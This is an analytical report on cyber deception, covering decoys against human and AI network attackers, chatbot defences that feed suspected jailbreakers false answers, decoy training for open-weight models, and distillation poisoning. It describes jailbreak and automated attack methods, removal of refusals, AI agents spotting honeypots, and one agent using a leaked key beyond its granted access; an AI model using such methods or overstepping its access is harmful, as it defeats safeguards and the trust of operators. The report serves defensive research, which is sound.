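The decoys hindered the testers, who reported far fewer successful attacks when decoys were present. More than half of the commands in which they typed a machine's address were aimed at a decoy. The decoys were also a dependable alarm, because every tester on a network with decoys triggered a decoy's alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

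Telling the testers about possible deception didn't stop them from falling for decoys. Those who knew ran into a decoy sooner and targeted twice as many decoys. The researchers think many of them went looking for the deception. They were only half as likely to try to log in to a decoy, though, which suggests they gave up on suspicious machines earlier. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys. That tester wrote that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," and also mistook several real computers for fakes.

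Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that decoys work. Among testers who faced decoys, those who knew about them reported slightly fewer successes than those who didn't, an average of 1.9 compared with 2.3. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures and left out non-significant results to save space, so some of the published differences could be due to chance. Warning testers about decoys that didn't exist had no statistically significant effect, although some of them blamed their failures on those decoys.

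The setting may have made the decoys seem more effective than they are. Adding 50 of them doubled the number of machines that the testers had to examine in one day, whereas more than half of the testers usually had a week or longer. Nobody was defending the network, and being caught had no consequences. On the other hand, the decoys were simpler than many commercial ones. *The Moonraker Study*, a separate experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, supports the main finding, as deception on individual computers stopped people from completing a specific data theft.

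These results suggest that a defender can publicly reveal that decoys exist, as long as their locations stay secret. The Tularosa warning was deliberately vague and left the testers suspicious of everything. The user guide in the earlier case study explained what set off an alert, and the testers used it to stay undetected. The results don't show how attackers would respond to a general public announcement, because in both studies the warning came from the people who had hired the testers. Attackers might never see a public announcement, or might dismiss it as a bluff.

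### Britain's national trials

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been testing whether decoys could help protect a whole country, and published its first lessons in *Cyber deception trials* (2025). According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the work involved 121 organisations and 14 companies that sell deception tools, and included ten product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment.

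Most of the organisations thought deception could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of attack. But the NCSC found few measures of outcomes, such as attacks stopped, so it based its conclusions largely on what users and suppliers reported. It also warned that badly configured decoys can miss attacks, create a false sense of security or even give intruders a way in.

Only 10% of the organisations announce that they use deception. The NCSC considers this a missed opportunity, because research suggests that attackers lose confidence when they believe there are decoys. The trials didn't compare organisations that announced their decoys with similar ones that kept them secret.

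The NCSC aims for at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 inside private networks and 200,000 in cloud services, along with two million honeytokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. At that scale, even organisations without decoys might benefit from attackers' uncertainty, as car owners without LoJack did.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

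Ferguson-Walter's explanations for why decoys work are largely psychological. Human attackers blame themselves, become frustrated or refuse to abandon a target after spending hours on it. It isn't obvious that any of this applies to an AI agent attacking on its own.

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) is a quick test of how tempting a trap is. Participants see text that an attacker might find on a system, such as a list of files, and mark the lines they would attack and the lines they would avoid as traps. Of the 174 questions, 80 contain nothing special, 23 contain a real weakness and 71 contain a trap, such as a tempting file called "keys.json". The 47 human participants, mostly security professionals, knew that traps were present. They attacked the trap in 37% of their answers to questions that had one, and recognised it in 15%. On a small set of questions, adding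 a trap also made them 22% less likely to attack a real weakness.

The security company Horizon3 gave the same questions to 21 AI models. Its July 2026 white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*, summarises the study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. The models attacked the traps 78.5% of the time. When a model wrote in its reasoning that something looked like a trap, it still attacked 73.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 said it suspected traps 98% of the time and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick said so 10% of the time and attacked 68%. Unlike people, the models weren't significantly distracted from real weaknesses. Horizon3 concludes that decoys are still good for detecting AI attackers but not for diverting them.

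Horizon3 sells deception tools, so it benefits if customers believe that decoys catch AI. Its article *Beyond the Perimeter* says the company also took part in the NCSC's trials. The test may also overstate how easily the models are fooled. They attacked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, almost the same proportion as the traps. A model that marked nearly everything interesting would produce this pattern, and there was no penalty for marking a line. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that the models answered each question in a single step, without tools or memory. In a real attack, an agent that suspected a trap could investigate further or look elsewhere first.

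Results from tests with working agents are more mixed. Tracebit, another company that sells decoys, let ten models attack a live cloud environment. According to hrbrmstr, just telling the models that there might be decoys sharply reduced their success. This is closer to the Tularosa results than to Horizon3's, where the models had also been asked to look for traps but still attacked most of the ones there. Nobody has established whether the difference comes from the instructions, the decoys or the test environment.

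Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a later test of seven models in 773 attacks, each lasting up to two hours. With ordinary canaries in place, the agents achieved at least one goal, such as reaching protected data, in 70 of 71 attacks. Tracebit then added nine traps designed to waste an agent's time or mislead it, and the agents succeeded in 13 of 70. One trap was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. With that trap alone, four of the models succeeded in 2 of 40 attacks, down from 39 of 40. This contradicts Horizon3's conclusion that decoys can't divert AI attackers.

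The traps worked least well on OpenAI's Astra, which still succeeded in eight of its ten attacks. However, it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9 and spent about $22 on computing instead of $6. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive and expects its methods to end up in their training data. It also reports that each completed goal became 23 times as expensive. Most of that increase came from the attackers completing fewer goals, since the cost of an attack rose at most about fourfold.

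Researchers without a product to sell have found smaller or more conditional benefits. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University designed traps that exploit language models' weaknesses, such as limited memory, and reported protecting all 11 practice machines they tested. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked what decoys add once the defender has fixed the real vulnerability, which most studies don't test.

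Ghifiardi built a mock records service with a page that leaked a real access key. In two trial attacks, a small AI model used the leaked key and never touched the decoys, which were in other places. Ghifiardi then ran 20 attacks, with an even smaller model, on each of three versions of the service:

| Version of the service | Attacks that stole the records | Attackers detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
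| Real key still leaking | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, so the fake key couldn't prevent any additional thefts. It did reveal the attacker, which matters if that attacker would otherwise look for another weakness. The model had the key's location in advance, so the test shows little about whether an agent would find the bait by itself.

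Ghifiardi also found a new kind of false positive. In one run, an AI agent with legitimate access had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy key, which looked leaked, and lost its access. Honest people rarely try a password they happen to find. If honest AI agents do, contact with a honeypot is weaker evidence of an attack than it used to be. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are easy to undo, such as the 15-minute suspension in the experiment.

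### Why traps suit a network better than a chatbot

A decoy loses much of its value once attackers know what to look for. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared AI agents that had only their raw scan results with agents that also had an explanation of the telltale signs of common honeypots. The agents without the explanation identified about a fifth of the honeypots, and those with it identified nearly all of them. Both groups had collected almost the same evidence, so the difference came from knowing how to interpret it. The explanation was a much more specific hint than the Tularosa warning, and it had the opposite effect.

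Owners can remove the signs that give a honeypot away, but often they don't. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey of 7,605 honeypots in which 27% had gone without an update for 31 months. They also found flaws in popular honeypot software that an intruder could use to disable a decoy or mislead its owner by falsifying what it records.

AI companies can use honeypots to protect their own networks, and Anthropic does, according to Tracebit. Defenders can also set up fake AI services to see who attacks them. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes an earlier project, HIVE-AI, that imitated five kinds of AI service, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In 20 days, it received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 internet addresses. As with other honeypots, any request was suspicious because no customer had a reason to use these services.

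A trap on a server that no honest person has reason to visit catches almost nobody but attackers. That advantage doesn't apply to the real ChatGPT or Claude, where nearly everyone has a legitimate reason to be there. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's million users are attackers, and the provider sets a trap that catches 90% of attackers and 0.1% of honest users. It would catch 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest people, so only about one in 12 of those caught would be an attacker.

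A product with millions of users can contain a honeypot if it has a part that no honest user would use. Valve, for example, caught cheats in its game Dota 2 with hidden data that ordinary play never touches. An AI company could similarly publish a fake access key where only someone searching for stolen keys would find it. Finding a question that no honest person would ask a chatbot is much harder, because students, novelists and security researchers ask about almost everything that attackers do. If a provider instead gives decoy answers to questions that its classifier flags as suspicious, some innocent people will get them.

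## Should an AI model give suspected attackers false answers?

A refusal leads an attacker to try again, but a decoy answer may convince them that they have succeeded. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several systems that exploit this difference. Some give decoy answers through a chatbot, and one hides decoys inside a model that anyone can download. Most of the chatbot tests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse.

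### Decoys in a chatbot

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to waste the time of attackers who start with innocent questions and work up to a harmful one. In the main example, a user asks whether politicians should be accountable, moves on to substance abuse among leaders, and eventually asks for an article falsely claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. Over three messages of such a conversation, the system's estimate that the user is malicious rises from 9% to 34% to 55%.

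HoneyTrap uses four AI agents, each with its own instructions. The Threat Interceptor pauses briefly and gives a vague reply. The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding answers to make the attacker think they are about to succeed, without giving them anything harmful. The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and reports on the attacker's methods. The System Harmonizer uses the other agents' output to decide how strongly to deceive the user.

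The researchers built a test set called MTJ-Pro, with 100 attacks and 100 ordinary conversations, each three to ten turns long. They compared HoneyTrap with four defences that add protective wording to the prompt. AI judges scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and an attack counted as successful if any answer scored 4 or more. A conversation counted as "misled" if any answer scored exactly 2.

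| Model | Attacks that succeeded, HoneyTrap | Attacks that succeeded, best other defence | Conversations "misled", HoneyTrap | Conversations "misled", best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 53% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 11.8% | 59% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 14.0% | 22.2% | 54% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.4% | 26.4% | 67% | 32.0% |

HoneyTrap did best on all four models, though they are all old now. The measure of misleading is weaker than its name suggests because it is based on the answers, not on whether anyone believed them. The other defences weren't designed to deceive anyone, yet up to 32% of their conversations counted as misled. A conversation can also count as both misled and successfully attacked.

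Li and colleagues measure how expensive an attack is by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. They take the average total per conversation, (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ, where *N* is the number of conversations and *T*ᵢⱼ is the number of tokens in turn *j* of conversation *i*. They report an improvement of 149% overall but only 39–62% on GPT-3.5, and elsewhere they write that attackers need 19.8 times the computing resources. Even a large increase may not matter much. If a conversation grew from 4,000 to 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, the attacker's bill would rise from 4 cents to 10 cents. The formula leaves out the attacker's working time, which could be worth far more, and the provider's own costs. Running the agents cut the number of answers GPT-4 could produce per second from 2.3 to 1.8.

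On the ordinary conversations, models with HoneyTrap scored between 7.1 and 8.4 for helpfulness, but the main results don't include scores for the same models without it. The conversations covered general tasks such as writing and mathematics, so they provide little evidence about what happens to a security researcher or a medical student whose question looks suspicious. Li and colleagues also tested HoneyTrap against "adaptive" attackers, who succeeded 2–17% of the time. These attackers packed their whole request into one carefully designed prompt, but nobody had told them to expect decoys.

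Other attackers automate the conversation. Their program uses one AI model to write a prompt and a second to score the target's answer, then uses the score to improve the next prompt. If the target refuses, the program keeps searching. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, make it stop early by giving it false answers that look like successful attacks.

The ProAct system waits until the protected model refuses a request. A separate model then reads a short summary of the request and writes a reply that looks harmful but isn't. The reply might be meaningless text in Morse code or Base64 (a common way of encoding data as text), presented as secret instructions. Another model checks whether the reply would pass for a successful jailbreak and, if not, sends it back for improvement.

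Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with four automated attacks on six models, using four standard collections of harmful requests. Averaged over the attacks and collections, ProAct reduced the success rate by 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. With the strongest attack on one collection, the rate fell from 100% to 9% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 99% to 64% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Against the same attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an existing filter on the model's answers let through 8–26% of attempts by itself and at most 2% when combined with ProAct.

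ProAct needs to catch a long attack only once if the attacker then stops, while an ordinary defence has to catch it at every dangerous turn. An attacker who knew about the trick could carry on after an apparent success or use a better judge. The researchers kept the attacks at their original settings, so their main results don't show how well ProAct would work against such an attacker. When ProAct could choose any disguise, its answers convinced the small model GPT-4.1-nano 99% of the time and a stronger judge, GPT-5, 89%.

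ProAct did not change scores on a standard test of following instructions, because it acts only after the model refuses a request. That result doesn't cover people whose innocent requests the model refuses by mistake. They would receive what appear to be instructions for a crime instead of a refusal they could dispute.

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) proposes a third approach, which uses bait to find out what a user wants. In its "Honeypot LLM", a filter removes usable details from the main answer while a small bait model adds a tempting follow-up question. If the user pursues the question, the system treats this as evidence of harmful intent. This approach is gentler than the other two systems because the main answer can stay truthful. However, a curious person might also pursue the question, especially since the chatbot suggested it.

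The Honeypot LLM stopped 98.05% of the attacks in a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences. The attack method adjusted its prompts in response to the model's answers, but the test didn't include an attacker who knew about the bait. The test also had no innocent requests, so a system that treated everybody as an attacker would have scored 100%.

Wu and colleagues describe their paper as "a very simple preprint" and promise larger tests. Their formula for the quality of bait also has a flaw. It combines *A*, which is 0 when the user clearly takes the bait, with *F*, which is 0 when the answer is safe and 1 when it gives a complete recipe for harm. The score is 2*AF*/(*A* + *F*), and lower must be better, since lower is better for both parts. But if the user clearly takes the bait, the score is 0, the best possible value, even when the answer was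 a complete recipe.

### Decoys inside a downloadable model

The developer of an open-weight model can't run agents like these once someone has downloaded the model. Users can also edit the weights to remove the model's refusals, and such versions usually appear within days of a popular release. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that this will happen and trains the model to become unreliable once its refusals are removed.

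Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, simulates the removal of refusals during training. In the simulated state, the model learns to give fluent answers with one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or the order of two steps. In its normal state, it learns to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer harmless ones as before. The first stage of training minimises

*L* = *L*(decoy) + *L*(refuse) + 2*L*(KL).

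The first term is small when the edited model produces the decoys, and the second is small when the unedited model produces its original refusals. The third measures how much the unedited model's answers to harmless requests differ from the original model's. In the second stage, an AI judge sorts the edited model's answers into those that would work and those that would fail, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that would fail.

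In a harmless experiment, Russinovich confirmed that the simulation was responsible for the difference. He trained a model to produce a fixed marker in the simulated state, and the marker appeared in 0.55% of answers before a real edit and 99.98% after one. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

Russinovich then tested eight models on requests for dangerous chemical and biological procedures. An answer had a "fatal flaw" if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. Seven met the targets set in advance. After the edit, 51–90% of their answers had fatal flaws, 27–84 percentage points more than without the defence.

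An AI model did most of this judging. A human expert who reviewed a sample agreed with about 86% of the AI judge's "fatal" verdicts. But the expert also found flaws in many answers the judge had passed, including answers from undefended models. Adjusting for the expert's judgments roughly halved the estimated benefit.

Fool's Gold went through harder tests than the chatbot systems did. In one, a simulated attacker took 64 answers to each request and combined the most common version of each detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8% of requests to Qwen3-14B, 25% to Gemma 4 31B and 63% to Qwen3.5-27B. On a larger set of requests to Qwen3-14B, the attacker was confident in 15 combined procedures, and 10 of those contained a false critical detail.

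Russinovich also retrained an edited Qwen3-14B on answers from another model without refusals, which reduced the share of its answers with fatal flaws from 83% to 30%. The same training with deliberately false answers did not help. Rewarding the model for complying, without checking whether its answers were correct, still left more than half of them fatally flawed.

The defence doesn't produce decoys if somebody jailbreaks the unedited model with a prompt. It is also useless once a version of the same model without the defence is public, so it would have to be in place at the first release. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

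### Does it matter how easily attackers can check?

If decoys work by making attackers do much more checking, they should work best where checking is slow or dangerous, as in a laboratory, and worst where it is quick, as with code.

Russinovich tested part of this argument by giving the simulated attacker a perfect checker, which could confirm whether a detail was correct but couldn't supply the right one. With Qwen3-14B, the attacker obtained a fully correct procedure for 4% of requests without the checker, 16% when the checker covered half of the critical details and 42% when it covered all of them. Even with every critical detail checked, the attacker failed for most requests, partly because the model never produced the right version of some details. In a real laboratory, each check could take weeks, use scarce materials or injure somebody.

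The claim about code has less direct evidence. ProAct's tests included requests about cybercrime, but AI models judged the answers by reading them, and the Fool's Gold tests were mainly about chemistry and biology. Still, a decoy exploit that fails every time an attacker runs it seems unlikely to fool them for long. It might fool them for longer if the code works only on an unusual target that they can't copy and practise on.

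ProAct's results complicate the argument because they depend on the check attackers use, not the best one available. The attack programs stopped because their AI judges accepted Base64-encoded text as a success, even though a computer can decode it in a fraction of a second. Defenders could lose this advantage as soon as the programs' developers improved the judges, whereas a laboratory experiment is harder to speed up.

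Common measures of jailbreaks can also miss false content. On one standard test, a grader gave edited versions of Qwen3-14B almost the same average score with the Fool's Gold defence (0.74) as without it (0.79). Among the highly rated answers, 98% of those from the defended model had fatal flaws, compared with 38% from the undefended one. When Russinovich put errors into 24 highly rated answers and scored them on another standard test, none lost any marks. Researchers who test safeguards could therefore be misled, as attackers are, and conclude that a model is more dangerous than it is.

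### When a decoy reaches the wrong person

Decoys work on people who can't tell that an answer is false, so they are most dangerous to innocent users who can't tell either. An attacker who has heard about decoys has a reason to check the answer, but a student who trusts the chatbot might use a wrong temperature in a chemistry class. A doctor treating a poisoned patient might expect symptoms at the wrong time, and a network defender who asks how a piece of malware hides might declare an infected computer clean. If the model refused to answer, all three would look for the information elsewhere.

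Such mistakes could be common. A provider using the hypothetical trap that catches 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users would deceive about 11 honest users for every attacker.

A procedure that fails isn't necessarily safe, either. Russinovich audited 448 answers and found that 6.9% of those from defended models might be more hazardous than the original procedure, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Of the 1,408 decoys written for training, 8.8% might also be more hazardous. If the 6.9% rate applied to the 1,000 honest users, about 69 would receive instructions that might be more dangerous than the correct ones. The number put at risk could be much lower, since most innocent questions don't ask for a hazardous procedure and many people wouldn't act on the answer.

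Decoys can also help an attacker. A convincing false procedure has to resemble a true one, and Fool's Gold tries to change only one critical detail. In practice it changed more, but the defended models still got about 12–37% of the critical details right, compared with about 52% for undefended ones. Someone with a second source could correct the errors and keep the rest. HoneyTrap and ProAct try to avoid this by providing no real procedure, which should make their answers safer but less likely to fool an expert.

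The false answers can also spread to harmless subjects. Once edited to remove refusals, the Fool's Gold version of GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct value in ordinary laboratory protocols about 10 percentage points less often than the undefended model. The average drop across seven models was about 3 points. Some people who use edited models only want fewer refusals, perhaps for fiction or security work, and may not know that the model contains decoys. Russinovich argues that any release would need a notice warning them.

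### Spoiling answers for rivals who copy them

AI companies also have a commercial reason to alter some answers. To hinder distillation, a provider may look for answers that still help a reader but are less useful for training a rival's model.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less effective for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but didn't explain how they would work. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

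According to TechInformed, Google's threat intelligence team has mentioned similar real-time defences, intended to make a copied model perform worse. Google says it continues to develop ways to detect and limit unauthorised distillation of its Gemini models.

More detail emerged in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code, in a routine update, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports. alex000kim (2026), a blogger who uses Claude Code every day, found a setting that sent Anthropic's servers a request to add fake tools (functions a model can call, such as a file search) to Claude's hidden instructions. Anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would collect the fake tools along with the real ones.

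A second feature replaced the text Claude writes between tool calls with a summary, so that a copier would miss the full reasoning. Anthropic switched it on only for its own staff. The code does not show how many customers' sessions used the fake tools. alex000kim thought a serious copier who read the code could get around these measures within about an hour.

Fake tools and summaries can leave the customer with a correct answer, so they are much less harmful than a decoy. *Protecting the Trace*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes similar efforts to "poison" the reasoning that a model writes out, so that a rival learns less from it while the original model performs as well as before. According to the paper, existing techniques need either heavy retraining or access to a stand-in for the rival's model.

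If these methods work, they may work even for code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A rival can run a program to see whether it is correct, but may have to train and test a whole model to learn whether the reasoning behind it is good training material or has been poisoned.

It can still harm legitimate users, such as a student who wants to follow the steps of a proof or a company that needs to audit how an agent made a decision. Targeting only suspicious accounts wouldn't fully solve this, because resellers mix traffic from copiers with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic found one network that did this across more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

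### Would a decoy break the companies' own honesty rules?

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a published constitution, which describes the model's intended values and behaviour. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may decline a request without giving reasons, but it shouldn't hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic regards as a form of dishonesty. A decoy goes further because it contains something false.

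OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has had honesty and transparency among its five main values since a revision in October 2026, and it also sets firm boundaries to prevent harm. Plainly refusing to help a would-be bomb-maker would respect those boundaries without dishonesty, though OpenAI could argue that deceiving them would respect the boundaries too.

A provider could try to avoid the conflict by keeping the deception outside the main model. ProAct uses a separate model for the deception, and Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June 2026 altered Fable 5 while it was running. In either case, the main model might follow its honesty rules while the company misleads the user. This distinction would matter little to customers, who see one product and cannot tell which part of it produced the answer.

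The June safeguard also raised two possible concerns about model welfare, which Anthropic recorded in Section 7.6 of the Fable 5 system card. Both involve Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

The first was that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model then showed apparent distress. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", a behaviour it had described in an earlier model. It tracked the problem through the model's outward behaviour and probes of its internal activations. The version Anthropic launched didn't increase apparent distress compared with the model without safeguards.

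The second was that the safeguard might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed the models, both automatically and by hand. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. In later answers, Mythos 5 preferred the visible safeguard, which switches to a weaker model, but still expressed some concerns about it.

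This evidence is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether a model can suffer, Anthropic ran the interviews itself, and Mythos 5's answers repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check them against the model's internal states. The findings also concern a safeguard that weakened the model's answers rather than making them false. But they suggest that attackers may also notice secret interference if it makes a model's reasoning visibly break down.

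### Could there be an exception?

Suppose a provider has strong evidence, drawn from many conversations and reviewed by trained staff, that a customer is trying to make a biological weapon. If the provider refuses to help or closes the account, the customer can turn to a model with weaker safeguards. A convincing decoy could keep them from looking elsewhere and waste months of their work, much as Clifford Stoll's fake missile-defence documents kept a hacker occupied. Few people would say that someone planning mass murder is entitled to an honest answer, and the possible benefit is large enough to justify some dishonesty.

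This argument would apply in only a few cases. The provider would need to be nearly certain that the person is an attacker, and the decoy would have to be safe for anyone who tried it, contain almost no useful true information, and still convince somebody who may know the subject. The conditions on the decoy conflict, because removing true details makes it safer but less believable. Russinovich, whose decoys are the most realistic of those above, says that the work doesn't establish how to make them reliably safe. A classifier alone would not give the provider enough certainty about the person. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests of its cybersecurity monitor, most flags were wrong.

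The case against any exception is that a refusal already withholds the dangerous information. A decoy adds only the attacker's wasted time and whatever the provider learns in the meantime, while it harms many other people. If a company admitted to giving false answers about dangerous biology, every honest biologist would have to wonder whether the answers they received were true. If it kept the practice secret, a leak or a careful customer could expose it, and users would then have good reason to suspect deception in other subjects too. Anthropic's hidden safeguard only weakened answers, yet people were still citing it five months later as a reason to distrust Claude.

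Russinovich warns that other people could use the same training for malicious purposes, to make a model give false answers under certain conditions. For example, a government could release a free model that gives accurate answers until somebody removes its censorship, and propaganda after that.

The evidence so far doesn't justify decoy answers in a public chatbot. The chatbot systems reduced jailbreaks, but their tests barely covered the innocent people most likely to receive decoys or the attackers most likely to expect them. A provider can deceive attackers with less risk in places honest users have no reason to go, for instance by planting a fake access key on its own network.

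## What do fraud, advertising and game-cheating teams keep secret, and does it work?

Banks, advertising platforms and game companies were dealing with dishonest customers long before AI chatbots existed. They often give a vague reason, say nothing, or wait before they act. They seldom use anything as elaborate as a decoy answer.

### Why card declines are vague

When a bank refuses a card payment, the shop's terminal or website usually shows little more than the word "declined". The customer can see the defence but isn't told the reason for the refusal, which may be a lack of money in the account, a mistyped number or suspected fraud.

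A more specific message would help a thief who has a card number but not its expiry date or three-digit security code. There are 1,000 possible codes and, if cards last up to five years, 60 possible dates. If a website reported which detail was wrong, the thief could find the date first and then the code, in at most 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 attempts. If every failure looked the same, the thief might have to try all 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 combinations. Banks usually freeze a card long before that, so thieves spread their guesses over many cards, but they still need far more guesses in total.

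Vague declines also inconvenience honest customers, but a bank can explain itself to them by texting the phone number it has on file to ask whether the payment was genuine. The message reaches the cardholder and not the thief. An AI provider can do the same when somebody has stolen an account, but this doesn't work when it suspects the account's real owner, because any explanation would go straight to the suspect.

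Banks don't appear to publish figures on how much fraud the vague wording prevents. *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025), the UK Home Office's progress report on its plan against financial crime, reports that the finance industry stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, or 67p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. That total covers all of the industry's defences, and the wording of a decline may account for very little of it.

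### The law against tipping off

A bank can choose how to word a decline, but it has much less freedom over what it tells a customer it suspects of money laundering. In the UK, banks, law firms and other businesses in the regulated sector must report such suspicions to the authorities in a suspicious activity report. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, known as tipping off.

The offence is in section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, reproduced in *Tipping off* (2019). It applies to someone who learned of a report through regulated business and reveals it in a way likely to harm an investigation. The same section forbids revealing that an investigation is under way or that the authorities are considering one. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine. Exceptions include some conversations within a company or between financial institutions.

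Even a change in a solicitor's manner could alert a client. The Law Society's guide for solicitors, *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation*, tells them to consider whether and how to change their dealings with a client after making a report.

A recent case tested whether the rule still applies when much of the story is already public. William Osmond, a solicitor, acted for a client who had lent £4 million towards an £8 million purchase involving property in Mayfair. The Serious Fraud Office came across the deal during its well-known investigation of ENRC, a mining company. A court convicted Osmond of tipping off, and on 28 July 2026 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, according to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal dismisses first tipping off challenge* (2026). *When ‘Everyone Knows’ Doesn’t Cut It*, from the law firm Cooley, explains that even when a wider investigation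 is famous, a professional may not tell a client about a narrower part of it that the authorities haven't disclosed. It made no difference that Osmond had learned of that part from the investigators.

Money laundering checks are therefore announced but unsignalled, and the law requires them to stay that way.

The main benefit is time to secure the money. A business that wants to go ahead with a suspicious payment can ask the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects it from prosecution if the agency consents. In one case from the National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet*, a business customer couldn't properly explain a payment, and its website looked basic and generic. The agency refused consent and passed the information to investigators, who suspected that the company's director was moving money for criminals. They got an order freezing more than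 £60,000. A customer who had known about the report might have emptied the account first. (The questions about the payment may have been a hint in themselves.)

### Do the secret reports work?

The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* count 866,616 suspicious activity reports between April 2024 and March 2025, or about 2,400 a day. Most came from banks and similar firms. About 57,700 of the reports asked for consent to go ahead with a transaction.

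Those requests led the authorities to withhold a record £382.6 million from suspected criminals, and decisions took 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). A single request accounted for more than £103 million of that total, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Without it, the total would have been below the £305.7 million of 2021–22. The requests led to 2,048 freezing orders and similar measures, or about one for every 28 requests.

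Reports can also help with cases that began elsewhere. Home Office analysts searched a database of criminal assets for cases that investigators had marked as assisted by a report. In the year ending March 2023, the reports helped the authorities deny criminals £230.4 million, 36% of the value of all the assets in the analysis, and helped with at least 73 convictions. That sum is small beside the £100 billion that criminals may launder through the UK each year. The Home Office takes the £100 billion figure from the National Assessment Centre, which calls it "a realistic possibility".

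The Home Office thinks its analysis misses some successes, partly because of the secrecy. Officials protect sources by removing identifying details from reports before passing the intelligence on, so an investigation team may never learn that a report contributed to its case.

None of this isolates the effect of not telling customers, which would require a comparison with a system that told at least some of them. The case for secrecy rests instead on the plausible argument that people move their money when they know somebody is about to freeze it.

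There is also little data on how much the secrecy harms innocent customers. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), collected figures on closed accounts in 2023. The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report* says that, in the central range of the data, firms had closed at most 3.4% of their personal accounts and 6.9% of their business accounts in a year. The FCA's later review, *UK payment accounts access closures update*, again found that by far the most common reasons for refusing, suspending or closing accounts were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. These figures don't show how many of the customers were innocent, or how many got no explanation.

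The regulator accepts that firms' response to money laundering has in some cases "led to problems for legitimate customers" (quoted in Mortgage Solutions' *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs*, 2023).

The tipping-off offence lets a bank explain some account closures. But if the bank explained all of them except those connected to a report, customers would soon work out what silence meant, so the bank has a reason to be vague with everybody. Its employees do too, because they risk prison if they say too much and the customer suffers most of the harm from vagueness. A customer who doesn't know about a report can't correct a mistake in it.

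### Google's secrecy towards paying advertisers

Google charges many advertisers each time someone clicks on their advert. A competitor, or the owner of a website that earns money by displaying the advert, can click repeatedly to run up the bill. Google tries to identify such clicks and leave them off the bill, but in the 2000s some advertisers thought it was missing too many. In an Arkansas case, Google agreed to a $90 million settlement that let an outside expert examine its detection system, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed ‘Reasonable’*.

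The expert was Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, who wrote *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* (2006). He visited Google three times, read internal documents and interviewed more than a dozen employees. The formal question was whether Google's efforts to detect invalid clicks were reasonable. Google's secrecy was only part of that question, but it turned out to be central to the dispute.

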